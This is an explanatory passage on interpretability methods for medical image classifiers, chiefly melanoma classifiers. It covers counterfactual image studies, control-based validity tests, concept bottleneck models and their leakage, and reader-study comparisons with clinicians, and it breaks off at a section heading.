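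In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, eye specialists could hardly distinguish generated counterfactual retinal images from real ones. But an image can look entirely real and still differ from the original in more than one feature.

Goyal and colleagues therefore recommend testing a method on a concept that must have a large effect, such as the class label, and on one that should have none, such as a randomly assigned dummy label. On pictures of coloured digits, their method estimated an effect of 0.152 for the class label, close to the maximum of about 0.2, and 0.003 for the dummy label. A method that fails either test is probably wrong, but one that passes both may still be wrong about the concept of interest.

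### Five dermatology classifiers

Editing irregular vessels in an image shows only how a classifier responds to those vessels, and would not have revealed the effect of ink. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues started from the classifier's output instead. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, later published as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023), they generated counterfactual images that changed a classifier's diagnosis, then asked dermatologists what was different about them. These images could therefore differ in several features at once.

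They studied five classifiers that were prominent at the time:

- DeepDerm, a reproduction of a well-known academic classifier
- ModelDerm 2018, an academic classifier whose later version received approval in Europe
- Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection, two smartphone apps
- a smaller imitation of the program that won a 2020 melanoma competition

All five performed unsatisfactorily on the one test set that was known not to overlap with their training images.

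For each classifier, DeGrave and colleagues trained a generator to alter images of lesions. It was trained to produce images that looked real, made the classifier give a requested output, and could be converted back to the original by the generator. In an earlier version of the technique, a second network compared the altered images only with real images that received the requested output, so the generator could learn to copy properties that those images shared but the classifier did not use. DeGrave and colleagues instead compared the altered images with all real images, to make such irrelevant changes less likely.

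The generator then produced two versions of each lesion, one classified as benign and one as malignant. For each classifier, two dermatologists compared 100 pairs from dermoscopic images and 92 from clinical photographs, without knowing which version was which. They said which version looked more like melanoma and described the differences. They used their own words for the first 100 pairs, and the researchers grouped these descriptions into a list for later use, which the dermatologists could still add to.

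Darker pigmentation of the lesion was the most common difference for every classifier, on both kinds of image, and appeared in more than half the pairs. It usually counted towards malignancy, as it does for dermatologists, except when ModelDerm classified dermoscopic images, which it had not been trained on. More colours also usually counted towards malignancy. DeepDerm and both apps responded to atypical pigment networks, and the competition classifier most clearly responded to a blue-whitish veil.

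The dermatologists also noted many differences outside the lesion. Hair usually counted towards a benign diagnosis in dermoscopic images. Prominent skin grooves counted towards a benign diagnosis for Scanoma and ModelDerm. Brown spots and pinker skin around the lesion counted towards melanoma for some classifiers and against it for others. In the Allen School's *More than skin deep* (2024), a University of Washington news article about the study, DeGrave says the pinkness may come from differences in lighting or colour balance and calls such influences "spurious associations". Some of the other cues may be relevant. Brown spots, for example, can indicate sun exposure, a risk factor for melanoma, although no established diagnostic guideline uses them.

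Pinkness was the only feature the researchers could change by itself. They shifted the colours of all 20,260 dermoscopic images and ran the altered images through the classifiers. Pinker images looked more benign to DeepDerm and more malignant to Scanoma, as the counterfactual images had suggested. The researchers could not confirm the effect of a pigment network this way, because no available technique could reliably add or remove one without changing anything else.

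The generator could also mix up features with different physical causes. Darker skin around the lesion counted towards malignancy for all five classifiers. They might have given higher malignancy scores to patients with darker skin, or only to badly lit photographs. DeGrave and colleagues could not tell which from the images, and regarded both as worrying.

These results support a partial match in features, since each classifier responded to at least some of the lesion properties that dermatologists use. They provide little evidence about how much weight the classifiers give each feature. The researchers counted how often the dermatologists noticed a difference, which depends on how common and how visible the feature is, as well as on how strongly the classifier responds to it. A subtle change can alter the output a lot without anyone noticing it. The influential lesion features that the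 paper describes include redness but not irregular vessels. Vessels are present in a minority of lesions and are often hard to see, so their absence from the list is not evidence that the classifiers ignored them.

### A generator with seven concept settings

Rahman and colleagues, whose control classifiers showed how a concept vector can pass a test without representing its named feature, tried to edit the checklist features one at a time. They generated images with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image by removing a little of the noise at each step. The model has seven settings, one for each checklist criterion, and each can range from 0 to 1. Its training images came from ISIC 2020, which has no labels for the checklist criteria, so another network, trained on the dermatologists' labels in Derm7pt, estimated them.

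To test how a classifier responds to vessels, the researchers generate an image with the vessel setting at 0, then regenerate it at higher settings, up to 1, keeping the starting noise and the six other settings the same. The effect for that image is the classifier's melanoma logit at 1 minus its melanoma logit at 0. The main results are averages of this effect over two groups of generated images. The six other settings come from the estimated features of real benign lesions in one group and real melanomas in the other.

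In the initial tests, 78.5% to 84.8% of the generated images had unrealistic colours, falling outside the colour range of 99% of real images. The researchers traced this to the starting noise, whose average values largely determined the average colour of the finished image. After they adjusted the noise to match a realistic colour, the share fell to between 6.6% and 13.3%.

They then used a separate network, also trained on Derm7pt, to measure what each setting changed. The settings for pigment network, vascular structures, pigmentation and regression each raised its matching feature more than any other setting did. The settings for blue-whitish veil, streaks, and dots and globules did not, so the main analysis covers only four of the seven criteria.

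Even these four settings changed features other than their own. Moving the pigmentation setting from 0 to 1 raised the checking network's score for pigmentation by 3.2 standard deviations, but it raised the score for blue-whitish veil by 7.2. The vessel setting lowered the score for pigment network by 1.1 standard deviations. Each effect in this study is therefore the classifier's response to everything a setting changes.

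### Why the first validity test failed

Before testing melanoma classifiers, the researchers wrote down a rule for deciding whether to trust the test. They would train two positive controls, each a classifier that detects a known feature, and one negative control, a classifier trained on randomly shuffled melanoma labels. For each positive control, the setting for the feature it detects had to produce the largest positive and significant effect in at least three of four groups of generated images. For the negative control, the largest effect had to be less than a quarter of the typical largest effect for melanoma classifiers.

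The pigmentation control passed, but the blue-whitish veil control failed in all four groups, so the method was not valid by its own rule. The vessel and pigmentation settings each moved the veil control's logit by 4.9, while the veil setting moved it by only 1.2.

The control was at least partly at fault. Its training groups differed more in vessels than in veil, so it is unsurprising that it responded to vessels. Only 41 of the 33,126 images in the collection had an estimated veil label of 0.5 or more, so most images in the "high" group had almost no veil. But the veil setting was also unreliable, so a better control might have failed too.

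### Matched positive controls

To reduce this confounding, Rahman and colleagues trained their 16 matched controls, four classifiers per feature, on paired images. The images in each pair differed by 2.14 to 4.17 standard deviations in the target feature and by no more than 0.158 in any other. They chose this design after the first pass rule had failed, but fixed the new rule before seeing the results.

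They applied the same controls to three other methods. Two were versions of TCAV: their own, and the one in Captum (a widely used software library) with its default settings. The third was a regression that predicts a classifier's logit from the feature scores and colours of real images, so it measures only association.

| Method | Matched controls for which it found the target | Controls labelled by the checking network |
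|---|---|---|
| Changing the generator's settings | 16 of 16 | 12 of 12 |
| TCAV, the researchers' version | 11 of 16 | Not run |
| TCAV, Captum | 0 of 3 | Not run |
| Regression on real images | 16 of 16 | 12 of 12 |

Captum's result is the least informative because the researchers ran it on only three matched controls and only at the last layers, where TCAV scores tend to be exactly 0 or 1. The fairer comparison, 16 against 11, favours changing the image over the researchers' own version of TCAV, though only for the layers and networks they tried.

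The regression also had a perfect record, so the other method's perfect record is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be. Association is misleading when the target is correlated with other features, and matching largely removes its correlation with the other measured features. A method that only measures association can therefore pass these controls and still fail on a real melanoma classifier, which learned from images where vessels, pigmentation and the other features occur together. Passing shows that a method can find a feature the classifier was trained mainly to detect, which is easier than finding the weight of one feature among several.

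The labelling network had supplied the labels for both the generator and the controls, so a mistake in how it labelled vessels would have affected the vessel setting and the vessel controls in the same way. The researchers therefore trained a second set of controls with labels from the checking network. For regression they found only 37 suitable pairs of training images, below their minimum of 50, so they could test only the other three features. All 12 controls passed. This makes a shared mistake less likely, but both networks had learned from the same Derm7pt images. The 12 results are not independent, because the four controls for each feature learned from the same pairs.

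### Classifiers trained on shuffled labels

A melanoma classifier might respond to a setting only because the setting changes the image a lot. A classifier with the same architecture, trained on the same images but with shuffled labels, gives an idea of how large such a response can be, because its labels have no connection with melanoma.

The first such classifier's logits hardly varied, even between very different real images, so every effect measured in logits was bound to be small. Its largest effect was 0.091 logits, compared with a typical 3.99 for melanoma classifiers. That ratio of 0.023 was far below the limit of 0.25, so the classifier appeared to pass the original test easily. When the researchers divided each classifier's effects by the standard deviation of its logits on real images, the ratio rose to 0.47, well above the limit.

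They then trained 17 more, for a total of 18 null classifiers. The results cast doubt on some common ways of interpreting such a test. Standard significance tests showed a positive effect in 13% of cases, although these classifiers had learned nothing about melanoma. Four of the 18 would have passed the rule for pigmentation controls. Eleven responded more to the pigmentation setting than to any other, so it means little on its own when a melanoma classifier does the same.

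The size of the response is more informative. In units of each classifier's own standard deviation, the pigmentation effect averaged 1.01 for the six main melanoma classifiers and 0.23 for the null classifiers. Five of the six exceeded 0.88, the 95th percentile of the null classifiers. That percentile is imprecise with only 18 null classifiers, but a fourfold difference in the average is hard to attribute to the size of the image change alone.

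### Pigmentation and vessels

The six main melanoma classifiers had AUCs between 0.870 and 0.913 on real images. The table gives the change in their melanoma logit when each setting moved from 0 to 1.

| Setting | Average effect | Range across the six classifiers | Checklist points for the criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pigmentation | +2.77 | +1.90 to +4.16 | 1 |
| Regression structures | +2.17 | +0.90 to +3.54 | 1 |
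| Vascular structures | +0.29 | −0.10 to +1.24 | 2 |
| Pigment network | +0.05 | −0.52 to +0.48 | 2 |

Across 15 classifiers, nine of them retrained, the pigmentation effect averaged +3.12 logits and was positive in every one. If a classifier gives a lesion a 10% probability of melanoma, a rise of 3.12 logits increases that probability to about 72%, while a rise of 0.29 logits, the average for vessels, increases it to about 13%.

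The pigmentation effect was also positive (+4.01 on average) in six classifiers trained on HAM10000, another collection of dermoscopic images. In these classifiers, the regression effect was inconsistent, and the vessel setting lowered the melanoma logit by 1.08. DeGrave and colleagues had used other classifiers and another kind of generator, and found that lesion pigmentation was the most common influence. Many melanoma classifiers therefore probably respond to something about a lesion's pigmentation.

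It is less clear which property the classifiers respond to. Clinicians using the checklist score irregular pigmentation, but the dermatologists in DeGrave and colleagues' study mostly reported darker pigmentation, which is a simpler property. Rahman and colleagues used a regression to divide the pigmentation effect between the measured changes in the images. In the six main classifiers, the change in pigmentation accounted for 0.38 to 1.38 logits and the change in overall colour for 0.38 to 1.40. The change in veil was large but accounted for only 0.09 to 0.50. Much of the apparent response to pigmentation may therefore be a response to colour.

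The small effect of vessels is even less certain, because in the regression on real images, vessels had the largest coefficient of the seven features for all six classifiers. Those coefficients could reflect an association with no causal role, as in the example of the classifier that responds only to uneven pigmentation. But the generator could also have obscured a real effect, because its vessel setting changed other features too.

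Suppose that a setting that adds vessels to an image also weakens the pigment network and other suspicious features. If the added vessels raise a classifier's logit by 0.8 and the weakened features lower it by 0.5, the measured effect is only +0.3, although the classifier responds quite strongly to vessels. Rahman and colleagues found this pattern when they separated the measured vessel effect into these two parts. The change in vessels contributed +0.40 to +1.25 logits in the six classifiers, and the accompanying falls in other features contributed −0.12 to −0.77.

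This evidence is only suggestive. The researchers chose the analysis after seeing the main results, and the measured changes explained only 10% to 29% of the variation in the melanoma logit. The method identified the target in all the vessel and pigmentation controls, but in only two of the four regression controls. In the HAM10000 classifiers, the vessels' own contribution was negative, so any hidden response may be specific to classifiers trained on ISIC 2020.

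### Comparison with the checklist

The order in the table is nearly the reverse of the checklist's. Pigmentation and regression, worth one point each on the checklist, had large effects, while vessels and pigment network, worth two each, had small effects. This would suggest that the classifiers weight the criteria differently from the checklist if the settings corresponded to those criteria, but there are several reasons to doubt that they do.

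The vessel setting represents whether vessels are present, not whether they are irregular, because the labels the generator depends on count regular vessels as present. The checklist gives two points only for an atypical vascular pattern, so a dermatologist who saw regular vessels appear in a lesion would have no reason to add points. A small response to this setting is therefore roughly what one would expect from a classifier that followed the checklist. The pigmentation labels do distinguish irregular from regular pigmentation, so the comparison between the two settings is uneven.

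The labels for pigment network also make that distinction, but possibly not very well. On 200 images labelled by experts at another centre, the checking network separated atypical from typical pigment networks with an AUC of only 0.58, hardly better than guessing. The generator used labels from a different neural network, but it was trained on the same Derm7pt images.

The settings also change their features by different amounts. Suppose a classifier adds 2 logits per standard deviation of vessels and 1 per standard deviation of pigmentation, which matches the checklist's ratio. If moving the vessel setting from 0 to 1 raises vessels by half a standard deviation, and the same move in the pigmentation setting raises pigmentation by three, the effects will be 1 logit for vessels and 3 for pigmentation. Pigmentation will appear three times as important as vessels, although the classifier gives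 it half the weight.

The generated images may lack the detail needed to show vessels. They measure 128 by 128 pixels. If an image spans 13 mm of skin, each pixel covers about 0.1 mm, and fine dotted or linear vessels could disappear or become a reddish blur. The classifiers also separated generated melanomas from generated benign lesions with an AUC of only 0.629 to 0.677, far below their results on real photographs. The generated images therefore seem to leave out much of what the classifiers use to recognise melanoma.

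Finally, no dermatologist checked what had changed in the images. The study used networks to detect whether a setting added vessels, and their training data contained few examples of vessels. Rahman and colleagues therefore present the contrast with the checklist as a question for clinical validation and don't claim that it reveals a defect in the classifiers.

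## Classifiers that predict clinical concepts before the diagnosis

Concept vectors and edited images help researchers find out what a trained classifier uses. A concept bottleneck model is instead built so that the diagnosis depends only on predicted concepts. If irregular vessels are one of these concepts and have a positive weight, the diagnosis depends on the vessel score by construction, but the score may not depend on the vessels in the image.

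### From image to concepts to diagnosis

Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced the concept bottleneck model in 2020. It has two parts:

ĉ = g(x)

ŷ = f(ĉ)

The first part, g, is a deep network that turns the image x into a list of scores ĉ, one for each concept. The second part, f, turns the scores into a diagnosis ŷ and is often a weighted sum. Developers can train the two parts one after the other, or train them jointly by minimising the combined error in the concepts and the diagnosis.

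Suppose f uses the points of the seven-point checklist as weights:

melanoma logit = 2 × (network + veil + vessels) + streaks + dots + pigmentation + regression − 2.5

If every score is 0 or 1, the logit is positive exactly when the lesion has at least 3 points. Suppose a lesion has irregular vessels and regression, like the 0.3 mm melanoma that De Rosa and colleagues describe, and g gives it 0.2 for vessels, 0.9 for regression and 0 for everything else. The logit is 0.4 + 0.9 − 2.5 = −1.2, a melanoma probability of 23%. If a dermatologist sees the vessels and changes that score to 1, the logit becomes 2 + 0.9 − 2.5 = 0.4, the probability rises to 60%, and the diagnosis changes to melanoma without retraining.

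This kind of correction is the main practical advantage of the design. When f is a weighted sum of scores on the same scale, anyone can also compare its weights with the checklist's points, which is hard to do with a TCAV score. The model scores concepts before predicting a diagnosis, much as an expert works through a checklist, but experts also diagnose by recognizing a lesion as a whole. All of this assumes that each score measures the concept it is named after.

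### Leakage

A soft concept bottleneck model passes the scores to f unchanged, while a hard one first rounds them to "present" or "absent" (or to one of several categories). In *Concept Inconsistency in Dermoscopic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Nápoles, Grau and Salgueiro (2026) note that soft models diagnose more accurately but have leakage. Leakage means that a concept score carries information beyond the concept itself.

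A concept score can leak other information even if the network estimates the concept as well as possible. Suppose some images are too blurred to show vessels, and that 30% of darkly pigmented lesions and 10% of lightly pigmented ones have irregular vessels. The best vessel scores for these images are then 0.3 for dark lesions and 0.1 for light ones. Both scores mean that irregular vessels are unlikely, but they also reveal how dark the lesion is. If f computes the melanoma logit as 20 × vessels − 4, the dark lesions get a logit of 2 (an 88% probability of melanoma) and the light ones get −2 (12%). The model is then diagnosing these lesions by pigmentation, although vessels are the only concept in its explanation.

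Leakage also makes concept correction unreliable. If a dermatologist examines one of the dark lesions, finds no vessels and changes the vessel score from 0.3 to 0, the logit falls to −4 and the probability of melanoma to 2%. Her correction reverses the diagnosis, even though the original score already indicated that vessels were probably absent.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of leakage. In inter-concept leakage, the score for one concept carries more information about other concepts than the true labels would. In task leakage, the score carries more information about the diagnosis than the true concept does:

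I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

Here C is the true concept, Ĉ is its predicted score and Y is the diagnosis. I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. Suppose 100 lesions have no vessels, and 50 are dark melanomas and 50 are light nevi. The true vessel label is the same for all of them, so it provides 0 bits about the diagnosis. If the dark lesions get a vessel score of 0.3 and the light ones get 0.1, the score provides 1 bit, enough to separate the melanomas from the nevi perfectly.

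*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) traces reports of the problem to two 2021 papers, one by Mahinpei and colleagues and one by Margeloiu and colleagues. Margeloiu and colleagues used heatmaps to check what the concept scores responded to, and found that the scores often didn't reflect anything meaningful in the image. A common early test restricts the model to concepts that are unrelated to the diagnosis. If the model can still predict the diagnosis from their scores, the scores must contain information beyond those concepts.

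*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) extends this test to the whole list of concepts. It orders them from least to most correlated with the label, then compares how well the learned scores and the true concepts predict the label as more concepts are added. The measure is 0 if the learned scores never do better than the true concepts, and approaches 1 as their advantage grows. The paper also warns that leakage is hard to detect because it doesn't directly harm a model's performance.

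Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, proposed a measure of leakage based on mutual information. They tested it mainly on synthetic data, where they could control the leakage, and found that leakage depended strongly on the number of input features and concepts. They left real datasets to future work, so their results show that the measure can detect leakage but not how much a melanoma classifier has.

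Accurate concept prediction doesn't answer the question either. *Open-Linguistic Concept Unified Learning for Cross-Site Interpretable Dermatology Image Diagnosis* (2026) reports a model that predicts the Derm7pt concepts with an AUC of 0.910, and concludes that the model's diagnoses rest on "genuine evidence rather than spurious correlations". The AUC doesn't justify that conclusion, because a vessel score can rank lesions with vessels above lesions without them almost perfectly and still vary with pigmentation among the lesions that have none.

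Rounding the scores removes the information in their decimals, so f receives only what a clinician would read in the list of concepts. Nápoles and colleagues therefore describe hard models as resilient to leakage by construction. But errors in the list can still carry information. If g predicts vessels in dark lesions that have none, f receives information about pigmentation labeled as vessels.

### Where the score comes from

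A network can also compute a concept score from the wrong part of the image, which is a failure of locality. For example, if lesions with irregular vessels tend to have pink skin around them in the training images, the network might compute the vessel score from that skin. The score could still be right for most lesions, so a dermatologist who checked the vessels would usually agree with it. This can happen even when no extra information leaks through the score's decimals, because a hard (yes-or-no) score can also come from the wrong place.

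In 2023, Raman and colleagues changed parts of the input unrelated to a concept and checked whether the concept's score changed. They found that concept bottleneck models often failed to learn where a concept was, even in simple settings where its location was fixed.

Patrício, Neves and Teixeira (2023) observed in *Coherent Concept-based Explanations in Medical Image* that the regions a model highlighted for a concept in dermoscopy images often didn't match where the concept was. To correct this, they used a separate network to outline the lesion and blacked out everything else. They also added a training penalty, the coherence loss, which increases as the activations for a concept that is present overlap less with the lesion.

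Blacking out the background should prevent the model from using surrounding skin, which influenced several of the classifiers that DeGrave and colleagues studied. It doesn't ensure that the model uses the right features within the lesion, which is a harder problem. The outline surrounds the whole lesion, so activations on uneven pigment satisfy the penalty as well as activations on vessels would. The study's eight concepts also don't include vessels. A stricter penalty would need reliable outlines of the vessels.

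### What the seven criteria leave out

Suppose a model had neither problem and recognised all seven checklist criteria exactly as the Derm7pt annotators did. It would still make mistakes if lesions with identical criteria had different diagnoses. Nápoles and colleagues counted how often this happens. They grouped the 1,011 cases by profile, meaning each case's labels for the seven criteria, including subtypes such as localised and diffuse irregular pigmentation.

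| Cases sharing the profile | Profiles | Cases | Melanomas |
|---|---|---|---|
| All melanoma, or all not melanoma | 255 | 705 | 116 |
| Some melanoma, some not | 50 | 306 | 136 |
| Total | 305 | 1,011 | 252 |

30.3% of the cases have the same profile as a case with the opposite diagnosis, and these include 54% of the melanomas. For example, four cases have irregular streaks, irregular dots and globules, and a blue-whitish veil. The checklist gives each 4 points, and two are melanomas.

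A rule that uses only the profile must give the same answer for every case that shares it, so it is most accurate when it chooses the more common diagnosis for each profile. That choice is correct for all 705 cases in the first row and 226 of the 306 in the second, a total of 931, or 92.1%. No hard concept bottleneck model can do better on the full dataset, however good its network is. The same limit applies to a dermatologist who receives the annotators' list without the picture.

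The limit is less restrictive if the aim is to miss no melanomas. A rule that flagged every profile containing a melanoma would catch all 252 melanomas and also flag 170 of the 759 other lesions, for a specificity of 77.6%. This is close to the 75% De Rosa and colleagues report for the checklist, although the rule here is chosen with the diagnoses already known. The criteria seem much more useful for identifying a group of suspicious lesions than for distinguishing the melanomas within it.

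The exact figure of 92.1% depends on this dataset. Dermatologists often disagree about the criteria, so some conflicts probably come from the labelling. Nápoles and colleagues argue that most are genuine, because the less common diagnosis makes up 31% of the cases in an inconsistent profile on average, more than they would expect from annotation noise. But many of these profiles contain few cases. Four of the five most ambiguous profiles they list contain only two, and one wrong label would be enough to make two cases conflict.

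Other aspects of the calculation make the limit too high. A profile with only one case can't be inconsistent, and the best rule is chosen with every diagnosis already known, so it would probably do worse on new lesions. A longer list of features could also raise the limit without being more useful. With enough features, every case would have its own profile and the limit would be 100%, even if the added features had no connection with melanoma.

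Longer lists exist, such as SkinCon's 48 features, but *Multi-Dataset Diagnostic Utility of Clinical Visual Concepts in AI Systems for Dermatology* (2026) notes that only a small fraction of digital dermatology images have manual concept labels.

Nápoles and colleagues also suggest using the limit to detect leakage, since a concept bottleneck model that exceeds 92.1% on the unfiltered dataset must be using information from outside the concepts. A model below the limit may also leak, so the check can't rule leakage out. The 92.1% limit is for the whole dataset, and they note that the limit for a particular test set can be higher or lower.

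Their remedy is to remove all 306 cases with inconsistent profiles. On the remaining 705, their best hard model reached a diagnostic accuracy of 0.90 with a concept accuracy of only 0.70. But filtering removes more than half of the melanomas, so a program that always answered "not melanoma" would already be right in 83.5% of the remaining cases. The gap between the two accuracies also means that many correct diagnoses came with incorrect concepts. In practice, clinicians still have to diagnose the ambiguous lesions that the filtering removes.

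A dermatologist looking at the lesion can also use the exact arrangement of its structures, the patient's history and similarities to earlier cases. But if developers let a model use information beyond the listed concepts to improve the diagnosis, those concepts no longer fully explain the diagnosis. Several recent designs try to manage this trade-off while coming closer to expert reasoning.

### Diseases as causes of findings

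Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2026), in *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, argue that most bottleneck models have the relationship backwards. Diseases cause findings, and clinicians infer the disease from the findings. Their model, XpertCausal, first predicts 11 findings from a chest X-ray. It then calculates which of six diagnostic labels would best account for them, using a formula known as noisy-OR:

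P(finding k) = 1 − (1 − λₖ) × ∏ⱼ (1 − ηⱼₖ)

The product runs over the diseases j that the patient has. The strength ηⱼₖ is the probability that disease j produces finding k, and λₖ is the probability that the finding appears for some other reason.

Suppose cardiac failure produces an enlarged heart with a strength of 0.7, and λ is 0.1. The probability of an enlarged heart is then 1 − 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.73 with cardiac failure and 0.1 without any disease. If 10% of patients have cardiac failure and we ignore other diseases, Bayes' rule puts the probability of cardiac failure in a patient with an enlarged heart at 0.073/(0.073 + 0.09), or about 45%. The model does this calculation for every combination of diseases at once. If pneumonia already explains an opacity (a pale patch on the film), the opacity becomes weaker evidence for cancer, much as it would for a radiologist.

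A radiologist rated each link between a disease and a finding as strong, weak or absent. XpertCausal starts from these ratings and adjusts the strengths during training, but it can't add a link that the radiologist rated absent. For comparison, the researchers trained a version without the ratings. The table shows the average link strengths in each version after training.

| Version | Links rated strong | Links rated weak | Links rated absent |
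|---|---|---|---|
| XpertCausal | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Without the radiologist's ratings | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.09 |

The first row is a weak test, because the zero is fixed and the other strengths started from the radiologist's ratings. The second row is better evidence that the weights match, because a model that had never received the ratings still put the three groups in the same order. But it also learned some links that make no clinical sense, such as a strength of 0.46 between pneumothorax (air around the lung) and an "unremarkable" X-ray. The labels may have caused this, since software extracted them from radiologists' reports by searching for phrases, and a report can call the heart unremarkable but also describe a pneumothorax.

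XpertCausal had an average AUC of 0.797, compared with 0.763 without the ratings, 0.736 for an earlier concept bottleneck model and 0.683 for a network that predicted the diagnosis directly from the image. A bottleneck does not usually help this much. The diagnostic labels came from the same reports as the concept labels, which may have favoured the models that learned both.

XpertCausal is designed to follow the same process as expert reasoning, but whether it does has not been tested. Rafferty and colleagues compared the model's top findings with those in the written reports, and they call a formal evaluation of the explanations by radiologists an important next step. There is also reason to expect the model's process to differ from that of radiologists. In the bronchiolitis experiment by Norman and colleagues, the patient's history changed which signs radiologists reported. XpertCausal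 predicts the findings once, from the image, and does not revise them in light of a suspected disease.

### Guidelines added after the diagnosis

Harmanani, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Encode Clinical Guidelines for Concept-Based Medical Reasoning*, designed MedCBR for breast ultrasound and mammography. Its written explanations refer to BI-RADS, the guideline that radiologists use to describe breast lesions and grade their risk of cancer. If h stands for the features that a network extracts from the image, the model computes

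ŷ = q(h)

ĉ = g(h)

explanation = R(ŷ, ĉ, guideline)

MedCBR predicts the diagnosis ŷ directly from the image features, not from the concepts ĉ. A language model, R, receives ŷ, ĉ and the guideline, and writes a justification. If a radiologist corrected a concept, the explanation might change, but the diagnosis would not. MedCBR therefore isn't a concept bottleneck model in the sense used here, although it grew out of that approach.

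The researchers also tried a version with a real bottleneck. Its AUC was 92.0% for ultrasound and 83.1% for mammography, compared with 94.2% and 84.0% for MedCBR. Making the diagnosis depend on the concepts would have lowered the AUC by about two percentage points or less on these two tasks.

A radiologist scored the explanations of 20 cases on whether they interpreted each concept correctly, combined the concepts coherently and assigned the right BI-RADS category. The researchers did the same for general programs that describe images in words. These are the results for ultrasound:

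| Program | Sensitivity | Specificity | Interpretation | Combination | BI-RADS category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5VL | 30.0% | 0.0% | 100% | 100% | 98.0% |
| MedGemma | 35.0% | 85.0% | 100% | 100% | 99.0% |
| MedCBR | 82.5% | 94.3% | 95.4% | 98.3% | 86.0% |

The two programs with the highest-scoring explanations missed about two thirds of the cancers. Harmanani and colleagues suggest that such programs pick whichever concepts give the simplest story, even when the image doesn't support them. The scores therefore measure plausibility, and MedCBR's high scores can't show that its explanations are faithful. MedCBR recognised the concepts better than the models it was compared with, but the study didn't test whether the diagnosis uses them, or with what weights. The resemblance to a radiologist's process is in the text that the language model writes after the diagnosis.

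### Paths around the concepts

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptM3oE*, describe a model that classifies brain tumours from microscope slides. It predicts five visible features, such as necrosis (dead tissue), and five biomarkers, which pathologists normally determine with special stains. For each concept it passes on a list of numbers instead of a single score:

ĉ = p × c⁺ + (1 − p) × c⁻ + ψ(z)

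Here p is the readable score, between 0 and 1. The lists of numbers c⁺ and c⁻ represent the presence and absence of the concept, and ψ(z) is a residual path that carries other information from the image. If a pathologist changed p from 0 to 1, the first two terms would change but ψ(z) would not. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* treats such bypasses as a direct route for leakage, and *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* warns that representing concepts as lists of numbers can increase leakage. Wang and colleagues included the residual path deliberately, because a fixed set of concepts may not cover everything relevant on a slide.

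The model did much worse when the researchers replaced the lists with single scores. Its macro-F1 (an average measure of accuracy across the tumour types, where 1 is perfect) fell from 0.747 to 0.368 with both levels of concepts, and from 0.749 to 0.415 with biomarkers only. Part of the drop may be due to poor training, since the single scores carried almost no information about the tumour type at any stage. But it is hard to argue from these results that the readable scores explain most of the diagnosis.

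The model's internal pathways suggest the same conclusion. The model combines four pathways, and the one based on the arrangement of cells had the largest average weight. The researchers call this pathway the model's "diagnostic 'heavy lifter'", but report that it learned relatively few of the concepts well.

For a correctly classified high-grade tumour, the researchers compared the six concepts that contributed most to the diagnosis with the reasoning of an independent neuropathologist. Five matched. The exception was cell division, which the pathologist expected to be high and the model scored at 0.019, although the report recorded six dividing cells in ten microscope fields. Such direct tests of whether features match are rare, but a single correct case can't show how often the model and the pathologist would agree. The comparison also can't show whether they weight the features similarly,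 because the pathologist didn't say how much each one counted. The researchers note that their measure of contribution doesn't show what removing a concept would do.

### A language model as the second step

In *A two-step concept-based approach for enhanced interpretability and trust*, Patrício, Teixeira and Neves (2025) replaced the classifier that predicts the diagnosis from the concepts with a language model. A vision-language model first scores the dermoscopic concepts. The researchers convert each score to "present" or "absent" and give the results as text to the language model, which classifies the lesion as a nevus or a melanoma. Neither model needs further training, and a dermatologist can correct a concept by editing the text.

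Without any worked examples in the prompt, the best combinations beat an ordinary concept bottleneck model's balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) by 8% on PH2, 1.5% on Derm7pt and 5% on HAM10000. To simulate correction by a clinician, the researchers replaced all the predicted concepts with the annotators' labels, which raised balanced accuracy on all three datasets. This increase is good evidence that the diagnosis depends on the words in the list, but it doesn't show what a dermatologist would gain by correcting one or two concepts, which is a more likely use.

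The researchers also added worked examples to the prompt, and a single example raised balanced accuracy on PH2 to 85%. They chose the training images most similar to the new lesion and gave the language model those images' concepts and diagnoses. This lets information bypass the concept bottleneck, because two lesions with the same list of concepts can get different diagnoses if they resemble different training images. The listed concepts are therefore no longer the whole explanation. However, dermatologists also use similar earlier cases, so this version may be closer to expert practice than the plain checklist.

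This design builds in the two-step process and tests how the diagnosis depends on named features. The features' weights are harder to examine than in an ordinary bottleneck, because a language model has no short list of weights to read. One could estimate them by adding or removing "irregular vessels" in many prompts and recording how often the diagnosis changes, then give dermatologists the same lists for comparison. The study included no clinicians, whereas Chanda and colleagues trained a melanoma system on dermatologists' concepts and tested it with its intended users.

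## Comparing models with clinicians in reader studies

Most tests of concept vectors, edited images and bottlenecks involve no clinicians. In a reader study, clinicians diagnose a fixed set of images under controlled conditions, and researchers compare their answers with a model's. Some reader studies measure how closely a model's explanations resemble the clinicians' own, while others measure how the explanations affect the clinicians' diagnoses. A model could do well on either measure without reaching its diagnosis the way a clinician does.

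### Measuring the overlap between two explanations

Suppose a dermatologist gives three features as reasons for a diagnosis: irregular vessels, a blue-whitish veil and irregular streaks. A model gives two, irregular vessels and regression structures. The Sørensen-Dice coefficient measures how much the lists overlap:

Dice = 2 × shared features / (features in the first list + features in the second list)

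One feature is on both lists, so the overlap is 2 × 1/(3 + 2) = 0.4. Overlap ranges from 0, for lists with nothing in common, to 1, for identical lists. If each list contains a single feature, the overlap can only be 0 or 1.

Unlike kappa, Dice doesn't correct for chance. If the dermatologist had picked three of the seven checklist criteria at random and the model had picked two, each of the model's features would have a 3 in 7 chance of being on the dermatologist's list. They would share 6/7 of a feature on average, for an expected overlap of 2 × (6/7)/5, or about 0.34. An overlap of 0.4 in this example is hardly better than chance.

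### A classifier trained on dermatologists' explanations

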